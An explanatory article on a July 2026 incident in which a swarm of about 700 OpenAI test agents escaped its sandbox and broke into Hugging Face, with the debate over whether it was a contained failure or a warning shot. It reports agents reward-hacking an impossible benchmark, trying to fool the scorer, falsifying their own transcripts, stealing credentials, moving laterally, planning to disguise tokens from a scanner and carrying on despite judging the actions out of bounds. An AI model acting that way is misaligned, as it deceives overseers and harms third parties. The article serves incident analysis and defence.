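# Swarms of AI agents attacking software and services: whether contained incidents foreshadow worse attacks

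## What a swarm of AI agents is, and what is in dispute

A swarm of AI agents is a group of AI programs that share information and divide work toward a common aim. In July 2026, about 700 agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, formed a swarm and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone or to work together. Hugging Face shut them out within days, and no one has reported major damage. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a newsletter column from late July, said that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. People have disagreed about those implications since the attack. Some regard it as a laboratory accident, and others as a mild early case of something much worse.

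### Agents and swarms

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system that powers a chatbot, with tools such as a command line or a browser and a task to pursue over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits, an agent runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, often for hours with no person watching. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a man who asked his agent in August to book a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list and moved the man up it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents "go rogue" in this sense when they take actions that their instructions never spelled out. This does not require consciousness, and Russell compares such an agent to a chess program that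 beats its opponent.

Each run of an agent leaves a transcript, a record of its commands, their results and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. A transcript therefore often shows why an agent acted as well as what it did. Much of what outsiders know about the July attack comes from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI made available to three researchers from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account. Transcripts are good but imperfect evidence, because some of the agents learned to falsify entries in their own.

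"Swarm" is a looser word. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security research group Cisco Talos, defines a swarm as agents that coordinate toward a shared objective, and sets no minimum number. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the same test and meant each to work in isolation. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 of them found a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared software store to exchange messages and files, and about 700 of those 1,200 went on to attack Hugging Face. The rest of the tens of thousands were not a swarm by that definition, despite their number. Press accounts sometimes confuse the number of agents that found the board with the number that attacked. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, for instance, says roughly 1,200 agents carried out the hack.

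Swarms also do legitimate work. OpenAI trains its models to start helper agents and exchange messages with them through a dedicated tool. Fetterman credits a group of around 10,000 agents, running for 88 hours, with the company's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. In July, the agents created their own message channel without approval.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suggests that rogue agents may be forming "tribes" rather than swarms. Some evidence supports this. The agents on the message board gave themselves names and took up different roles, and Wijk and colleagues describe one coordinator that sent out hundreds of assignments, some of which the recipients passed down to other agents. Insects in a swarm don't delegate work like this. But security researchers and the press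 have settled on "swarm", which has the advantage of assuming little about how the agents regard one another.

### How agents break in, and why they would

AI companies test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. When they test hacking skill, they also switch off some of the model's usual safeguards to find out the most it can do. Many tasks require some opening in the sandbox, since an agent that writes software needs to install packages of existing code. OpenAI used an internal software store that fetched packages from outside for the agents. The store was connected to both the agents and the internet, and the agents got out through it.

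They did this by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker when someone first exploits it. No fix exists, so even a company that installs every update promptly is exposed. Intruders can also exploit flaws the maker knows about in systems that have not yet been updated. On 19 July, other agents at OpenAI adapted a published attack on a recent flaw in the Linux operating system to the machine they were running on.

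An intruder who has got into a system can often go further just by logging in with credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys. Some credentials have been published by mistake; one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Intruders steal others from machines they already control. This theft allows lateral movement, in which an intruder uses the credentials stored on one machine to log in to the next, gaining wider permissions along the way until it can act as an administrator. Each of these logins can look like one by an authorised user.

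The usual explanation for why an agent would do this during a test is reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. During training, a model is rewarded for good results, and the behaviour that produced them becomes more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received the reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

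The test in July was ExploitGym. Each of its tasks names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. An unreleased OpenAI model, the internal research model, drove most of the activity (METR calls it HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model"). OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both describe reward hacking, but their accounts of the motive differ a little. OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, likens the agents to students who steal an answer key and then go searching for the surveillance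 footage.

### "Contained" and "warning shot"

An attack is contained if someone or something cut off the attackers' access before they caused known lasting or wide harm. The attack on Hugging Face was contained in this sense, although OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the attackers accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with the models the public uses. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, says they reached five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test.

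Containment in this sense is weaker reassurance than it sounds. It covers known harm only, and it depends partly on what the attackers were after. These agents wanted information about a test. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* accepts that the attack did no major damage, but adds that the costs might have been far greater had the swarm chosen a target with weaker security and more critical importance. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation that ranks loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem.)

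A warning shot is a visible, non-catastrophic incident that reveals a danger in time to act on it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for policymakers by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, applies the term to the July attack without reservation. Cotra goes further in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode: "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The label implies that further danger is still to come, so anyone who thinks the attack was a fluke has no reason to accept it.

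Whether people heed a warning is a separate matter. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes several earlier incidents that could have served as warnings but that officials mostly ignored. It suggests that people may have taken the July attack seriously partly because a well-known AI company publicly said it mattered.

### Unauthorised and human-directed swarms

News coverage often fails to distinguish between two kinds of swarm. An unauthorised swarm attacks without anyone telling it to. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was unauthorised, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of its type. In a human-directed swarm, a criminal, a state or some other attacker sets up the agents and directs them at targets. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a cybercriminal who used such a swarm against more than 100 companies.

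An unauthorised attack is evidence of whether agents will take harmful steps that nobody asked for, and whether the developer's sandbox and monitoring will stop them. The damage depends on what the agents' task happens to require, and the remedies lie largely with the developer, in how it trains, isolates and monitors its agents. With a human-directed swarm, the intent to do harm is there from the start, and the uncertainty is over how much skill an attacker can obtain and at what price. The remedies lie with whoever controls access to capable models and with the defences of every possible target. Even many criminal attacks would therefore not show whether agents at an AI company will break out of their next test, and a perfect sandbox at that company would not stop a criminal who runs agents elsewhere.

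The two kinds are still connected, since a person could try to order a swarm to do whatever another swarm did without being told to. OpenAI's agents had few tools in their sandbox and used public internet services instead, which made their activity easy to follow. Fetterman notes that attackers' swarms largely replace those services with purpose-built infrastructure, which removes some of the traces. Detailed public knowledge of how swarms behave therefore comes largely from the unauthorised kind.

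Schneier asks how the July attack differs from the Morris Worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab. The worm was a self-spreading program that a student released in 1988, and it disabled a good part of the early internet. One difference is that the worm followed instructions its author had written, while OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face themselves after inferring that it might hold material about their test.

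Some incidents are hard to classify as either human-directed or autonomous. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts a breach of a Mexican water utility in which attackers relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to the security firm Dragos, the attackers had not planned to touch the utility's physical control systems, but Claude identified those systems unprompted and drew up a route to them. The attack counts as human-directed because people launched it, though they did not order one of its most alarming steps, and no one has described a swarm being involved.

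### What "foreshadow" can mean

The statement that the July attack foreshadows worse ones combines three claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

One claim is that such attacks will recur. This can be tested by counting incidents. 80,000 Hours lists cases that came to light after the attack on Hugging Face, including three in which Anthropic's models left a test environment and intruded on real companies. The count depends on whether it includes lone agents and failed attempts, and on whether ten incidents with the same cause are treated as ten pieces of evidence or one. Recurrence alone is not very frightening, because small accidents recur in every industry.

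Another claim is that later swarms will be more capable, finding flaws faster, getting through better defences and reaching further. Tests of hacking skill and comparisons of successive incidents can help assess this claim. More capable swarms would not necessarily do more harm, because defences may also improve, and a highly skilled swarm pursuing only its test results may leave most of what it reaches alone.

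Another, separate claim is that the attacks will become harder to detect. The relevant evidence is who noticed past attacks and how long it took them. In July, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

This last claim also makes incident counts harder to interpret, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. The number of known attacks would fall if swarms became good at hiding, just as it would if developers had solved the problem. Hiding also matters to the other two claims, because it affects whether defenders can learn from an attack. Frequent, capable attacks would do damage, but if they were conspicuous, defenders would have repeated chances to learn from them, which even a rare capable swarm would not provide if nobody saw it.

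### Three views of the attack

Some see the attack as a containment failure with known remedies. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an "outlier scenario", and *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a security bulletin from the SANS Internet Storm Center, draws lessons from it about which channels a sandbox should guard. Others, including Cotra, fear that a later swarm would hide well enough for serious harm to arrive without clear warning. A third group expects the first serious harm to come from people who direct swarms, whatever unauthorised swarms may do later.

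These views are compatible. In the report that describes an outlier, OpenAI also advises companies to treat deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat, and it expects those attacks to be more sophisticated than the one its own agents carried out.

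## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Three long accounts cover the attack. OpenAI wrote a technical report from its own logs and its models' training records. Wijk and colleagues worked from the agents' transcripts and their messages to one another. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the break-in from the victim's side. The accounts agree on the general course of events but differ on some particulars, mainly the agents' motive and whether there was one attacker or many. Times are in UTC.

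### First notes, May to early July

The agents began leaving each other messages during training exercises unrelated to hacking. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files, which it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to make the shared software store fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note in the store asking whoever found the file to upload it. On 13 May, other agents found such notes while probing the store and began adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for downloading software.

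One of the agents that needed the protein file did have internet access. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's access token that was already exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small relay there for web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode with the July attack, but agents had been using both a shared noticeboard and other people's Hugging Face credentials at least six weeks before it.

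OpenAI trained the internal research model while the store offered both a message board and a way onto the internet. A timeline that Willison, a software developer, drew up from a talk OpenAI gave in August dates the start of a training run for an unreleased model to 7 May. The internal research model is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available OpenAI model that drove the other 5% or so of the attacking agents, and it was trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had hardly changed, but that the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, had risen sharply.

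On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a flaw in the store to make themselves administrators. They exchanged commands and credentials on the board for about a week, until their traffic brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI switched to a rebuilt store on 6 July, which erased the messages, and let its hacking tests resume the next day.

### The new message board

The first agent that Wijk and colleagues could follow started at about 21:00 on 7 July. The agents all fetched software from the same store, where each could see traces of what the others had fetched. By 17:00 on 8 July, a few agents were passing messages through the store.

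An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the important board later that day. It had concluded that the task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to use produced output that the program threw away. It had also noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names, so it wrote a request for ideas as a folder name. Wijk and colleagues date this request to about 23:00. OpenAI dates the board from 16:01, probably because it counts from the first folder rather than the first request.

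Three hours after that request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. New arrivals reacted with excitement; one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". They often understood terse messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. PHASEONE10841 seems not to have realised that it had started the board, and to have thought that many agents had come up with messaging at the same time. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The raw record has about 1.2 million entries, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit it into folder names.

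The board had its first big result within hours, when agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its hidden data. Any agent could then calculate the answer to any task. The agents did not just submit these answers, because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, and attacked another company in the attempt. OpenAI ran no such check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have had perfect scores just by submitting the calculated answers.

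On the morning of 9 July an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841, but it could use much more computation before it had to stop. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings, and the new agent became the board's main organiser. It set agents to work on three ways of beating the imagined check: swapping the test's target programs for easier ones, interfering with the scoring, and altering the record of what they had done. Most of the activity on the board went into these projects until the attack began. The organiser seems to have given Hugging Face little priority.

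On 9 July the agents also took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, to get a more convenient route to the internet. The sandbox became their main base outside OpenAI. Modal says its own platform was unaffected. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, in the summary that Schneier quotes, draws on logs that the company retrieved from this sandbox.

### From exposed credentials to the break-in

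On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials by asking the board whether anyone had a login. It had found a dataset on the site recording another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, but the owner manually approved each reader. At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c posted credentials it had found in a public dataset. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. The agents spent the rest of that day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, others went unanswered, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots.

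The agents broke into Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, when a dataset that 38148c had uploaded caused one of the company's servers to return internal files. Those files contained credentials for the systems that run the live service, and by 05:04 the credentials were on the message board. Another agent did the same and posted instructions. Until then, only about a fifth of the agents on the board had been working on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of 533 agents active on the board around this time soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

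At this stage the agents could read files on Hugging Face's servers but could not run commands there. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 found a way to run them. Other agents then planted a small program on the servers that collected instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and sent results back the same way. This let the agents control many machines through Hugging Face's own website. From each machine they gathered credentials that gave them access to others. By late evening they had keys to Hugging Face's private network and code repositories, and a working login to its internal messaging.

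According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first command on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in under 13 hours. Some of that access only let them view things, but some let them create programs with wide powers over the machines. In all, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face.

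On 12 July the agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They also encrypted a smaller private archive and posted it in five parts to a public dataset. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 July they were copying Hugging Face's source code, and they took four private repositories. They proposed a change to one repository, but it never reached the live service.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attackers took from 9 to 13 July. noze's summary of the company's account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives daily totals of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. The 9 July total is high mostly because the agents were setting up their outside base; none had yet entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) reports that Hugging Face thinks a human attacker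 could have found the same weaknesses, but not as quickly.

### How the swarm organised itself

The agents organised much of the board in response to small practical problems. So many messages piled up in one place that the listing reached 14 megabytes, so one agent made itself a mailbox, a folder where others could leave replies. No others used it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Others began to copy it about eight hours after that, and by 13 July more than 19,000 messages had gone through mailboxes. Agents that found they had the same task formed teams of what they called "exact duplicates".

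Agents received work mainly by assignment. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the chief organiser sent about a fifth of all assignments on 9 July. Its share had dropped to roughly 5% by 11 July, when coordinators emerged within the attack itself. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to the chief organiser. During the attack, JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, sorted participants into "lanes", each with its own part of Hugging Face's systems to explore.

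To avoid interfering with each other, agents posted HOLD to make others wait and VETO to block a plan, and they recognised "owners" of shared files. Sometimes this worked well. One team had placed a modified test program in the store, and it disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but held off because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no veto came. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

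Any agent could post on the board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. Each signing agent published a public key that anyone could use to check that later messages came from the same source. Nineteen agents had published keys by the end of the day, and between them they sent 429 signed messages.

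Some agents gave up their own task for the group. An agent shut down once it submitted its work, so it never saw the scorer run. One agent proposed leaving behind a script that would report on the scorer to the board after the agent shut down. The script could spoil that agent's own result, and only the others could benefit. The chief organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. On 11 July, one volunteer's script, which about half a dozen other agents had helped with, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

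Other experiments were even riskier, and an agent authorising one of them asked the volunteer to accept "permadeath". Recruits were not always willing. An agent called KAM1196A promised to try knocking out its own target program, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and KAM1196A appears to have given in.

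The agents probably sacrificed less than it seems, because many of the volunteers had already seen a calculated answer in their own transcript. They called this being "poisoned" and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Recruiters appealed to this belief. But it doesn't fully explain the agents' cooperation, because they also shared discoveries freely when they had nothing to gain, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding.

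### Where the coordination broke down

The rules depended on agents choosing to follow them, and many did not. One agent found its files overwritten despite its HOLD, so a job about to start would run the wrong program. Another announced a risky plan, invited vetoes, and went ahead after about 40 seconds without a reply. At least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some runs ended because an experiment went wrong. On 9 July one agent urged another, 53927, to try forcing a reset of its own computing environment, because this might also reload the test's target program. Agent 53927 announced that it was about to try this, then sent no more messages. Within ten minutes other agents were warning against repeating the experiment.

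Environments did sometimes reset on their own, and the agents tried hard to find out why, but they came up with a series of wrong theories. They first blamed memory shortages, until too many resets happened without one. Then an agent declared that resets came at regular intervals and told a team to get ready for the next wave, which did not come when predicted. The large waves around midnight on 10–11 July caught them by surprise. An agent built a working system to monitor resets only after those waves, and Wijk and colleagues think the system revealed one fairly minor detail.

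The attack rested partly on a guess of this kind by some agents, including the chief organiser, that Hugging Face might host the ExploitGym target programs or part of the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not find out where the agents got this idea. Agents assigned to look for a connection found none, and the organiser seems to have lost interest. By 13 July the swarm had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

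### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues used a model to label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts, in a private dataset | 89 |
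| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test's target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly to get solutions or records of other attempts. These figures are rough, since Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely, and an agent could want old attempts either to copy an answer or to see how the scorer had treated them. Even so, they are evidence against Hugging Face's July interpretation, made without access to the agents' reasoning, that the agents were only trying to steal answers.

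Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One of them, JAN183411, knew that another agent had already searched one set of records and found nothing useful. It carried on because other records might contain something, it had a large budget, and it could "help broader ecosystem".

None of the accounts describes an agent that set out to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a command that could have destroyed something in the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This caution need not have been ethical, since an agent looking for information on a server has no reason to wreck it. In at least one case, though, the transcript shows an agent giving an ethical reason. It had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face machines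 and decided not to use it that way, citing "huge ethical risks" in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, but it kept exploring with stolen credentials.

Agents often wrote that their actions were out of bounds. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the test. One agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Far more often, agents raised the problem and carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

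The agents sometimes set odd limits on what they would do. When one asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account to request access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to have been 38148c, which had found the exposed credentials and first got into Hugging Face's servers.

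No agent told a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as the authority.

### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues list as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they think an outside process probably shut the agents down. The agents are unlikely to have exhausted their budgets simultaneously, because they came from two batches with different starting times and none had been discussing a shared deadline. If an outside process did stop them, they most likely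 never got to submit their work, and nobody can say whether the attack would have improved their scores.

The shutdown weakened the attack but did not end it. According to OpenAI, the remaining agents downloaded the large CyberGym file, stole more credentials and copied the source code after 01:30 on 12 July. They did this without any of the 11 coordinators, using credentials and access that the group had already gained. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July by revoking the stolen credentials and asking Modal to block the agents' access to the hijacked sandbox.

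The agents did not seem to understand what had happened. One decided that a service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another posted on the board that a token had stopped working. They still had access to the software store, where they had made themselves administrators again that same day. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

### From one agent to hundreds

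Early reports described a single attacker. In its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and said it did not know which model was behind it. It used the word "swarm" only for the many short-lived sandboxes from which the attack seemed to come. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, the day before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, also referred to a single agent. Even the detailed timeline of 27 July, written when the source was known, refers to "the agent" throughout its summary, and Willison and Schneier both used the singular too.

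Hugging Face's mistake is easy to understand because the company worked largely from logs in one outside sandbox, where hundreds of agents were using the same stolen credentials and each other's tools. The agents divided up the work on a message board inside OpenAI. In August OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using improvised message boards since May. Wijk and colleagues published the figure of about 700 attackers on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

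The correction means that different agents trying different things at once may often have looked like one intruder repeatedly abandoning failed attempts and starting new ones. The care that Carreira noticed was also the behaviour of many agents, some of which may have been more careful than others.

### Limits of the evidence

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour covers a short period. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything Wijk and colleagues read dates from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. Information about May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, as does the account of what agents did inside the company's systems after 13 July.

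Within those dates the record is good but has gaps. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and linked all but one to an agent whose transcript they had. From this they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified. Most transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time. In tests of this method, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Times from OpenAI's logs do not have this problem.

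A harder problem is that Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself driven some of the attacking agents. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The model produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

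They warn that this may have made the agents look better-intentioned, more impressive or better coordinated than they were. The warning applies most to the stories of teamwork and sacrifice and to the table of motives, because these depend on a model's judgement about what mattered in a transcript. The number of signed messages is more reliable, because anyone with the record can check a signature.

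Access to more transcripts had already changed the investigators' understanding considerably. OpenAI later estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits held only about 30% of the relevant activity. From those, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They realised that it was the name of an agent only on the third visit, when they had about 1,200 more transcripts. They did not look into whether these agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because that was not among the agreed questions.

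## The case that the attack was a contained failure

On this view, the attack was an accident in a poorly built test environment. OpenAI took a model it did not plan to release, removed the protections its products have, and gave it hacking tasks, some impossible. The agents got out through one shared service, which OpenAI has since removed from that environment. If the attack needed all of these conditions at once, engineers can prevent a repeat by changing any one of them.

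The limited damage also fits this view. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys. The company found no unauthorised software that had reached users and no bulk copying of its database. But Dubach warns against reading too much into this, because the agents opened one file of secrets containing 136 keys and had permission to change code.

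### The conditions of the test

OpenAI's products normally have several layers of protection. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block high-risk hacking. A system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each task, tells it to stay within bounds. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

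OpenAI used none of these in the July test. Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, defends leaving out the classifiers: "you cannot understand a capability you refuse to measure." (Mogull is chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.)

OpenAI blames the attack on a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, a model that kept working for very long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up there about 47 times as often as one of the others.

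Wijk and colleagues explain how an impossible task could lead an agent to the board. ExploitGym tasks concern flaws in existing software, so an agent looking for a way to cheat often thinks of downloading another version of the program or looking up how to attack it. Either idea leads it to the software store.

ExploitGym gives a higher estimate of impossible tasks, about 30–40%. It counts tasks that can't be solved through the specified flaw, though an agent can sometimes get the right answer through another flaw. This probably explains the difference between the two figures.

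OpenAI also gave its agents different budgets for reasoning, some far larger than its products offer. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part in the message board. This may be because an agent that works for longer has more chances to come across the board, rather than because long reasoning makes it less scrupulous.

The common password let agents start leaving notes in May, but by July the problem was the shared store. OpenAI withdrew the password from new research work on 5 and 6 July, and the July board worked without it.

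Some of the agents that joined the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so joining did not require the internal research model's special training in persistence and teamwork. One Sol agent reproduced the exploit that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the servers blocked its attempts to go much further. Sol was also running with reduced safeguards. The internal research model started the board and led the break-in, so its training may still have been necessary for the attack to begin.

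### Testing the production safeguards

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents taking ExploitGym compromise infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it tends to give research models with a production set-up, which used the system prompt and tooling from Codex (in another passage, OpenAI names ChatGPT instead). In preliminary experiments, the production set-up could cut the rate of such compromises by more than 99%.

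OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over a set of transcripts from the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The company says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe too.

The hundredfold drop is the best evidence that the attack was a contained failure. It suggests that whether agents attack infrastructure depends heavily on their instructions and tools, both of which are easy to change. The drop is a little surprising, because the July agents had already been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, yet they spent days trying to get around those instructions. The production set-up apparently restrains agents better than that rule did, but OpenAI does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the tooling.

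The figure warrants caution. OpenAI says the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe its best result rather than a typical one. It does not give the starting rate, the number of runs or the names of the models it tested. Wijk and colleagues could not check the result independently because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their agreed questions and OpenAI had cut off access to the internal research model.

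Even a hundredfold drop might not be enough at the scale of the July test. Suppose one agent in 50 attacked infrastructure under the generic instructions. With the production set-up, the rate would be one in 5,000, or six among 30,000 agents. Six agents might achieve little alone, and a message board might never become active with so few rule-breakers. But in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, and OpenAI does not say whether agents in the new test could read messages from agents that had already broken the rules. A rate for agents working alone would not show how a group behaves once one of them has posted working credentials.

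The result for the automatic reviewer has a different weakness, which is that the July agents did not face this reviewer and so were not trying to get past it. They did try to get past other automatic checks. When a scanner rejected a file because it contained a stolen token, one agent planned to disguise the token. Agents that knew about the reviewer might have disguised their commands as well. Mogull, writing before OpenAI published these tests, argues that a system approving actions one at a time from a fixed list would have allowed every step of the attack, because the danger lay in the sequence. OpenAI's result suggests that a model that judges commands in context does better than a list, but its flags only help if someone or something then stops the agent.

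The classifier result is the least informative about future accidents, because a filter that blocks hacking will also block a hacking test. The filter might not have stopped the agent that tried to break into the software store in May, because that agent was filling in a spreadsheet, a task unrelated to hacking.

### An ordinary security failure

Many security practitioners blame OpenAI's engineering. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) quotes two of them. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research said that a report of a model escaping its sandbox could also be described as an admission that you built the sandbox wrong.

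Klonick, a law professor, thinks the evidence shows "ordinary firms that cut corners". Klonick argues that OpenAI's account also serves as an advertisement, because it presents a control failure as proof of how powerful the company's models are. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, similarly argues that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident" and that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility.

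The methods were familiar too. Mogull says a practitioner would recognise every move, from the weak point in the software supply to the stolen credentials. He recommends defences the industry has long urged, such as strict limits on outgoing traffic and separate network zones. Some researchers also blame the victims' weak security. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Kyle Ryan of the security start-up Pensar calls the episode "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says someone had left "the front door" open on some of the other services the agents used.

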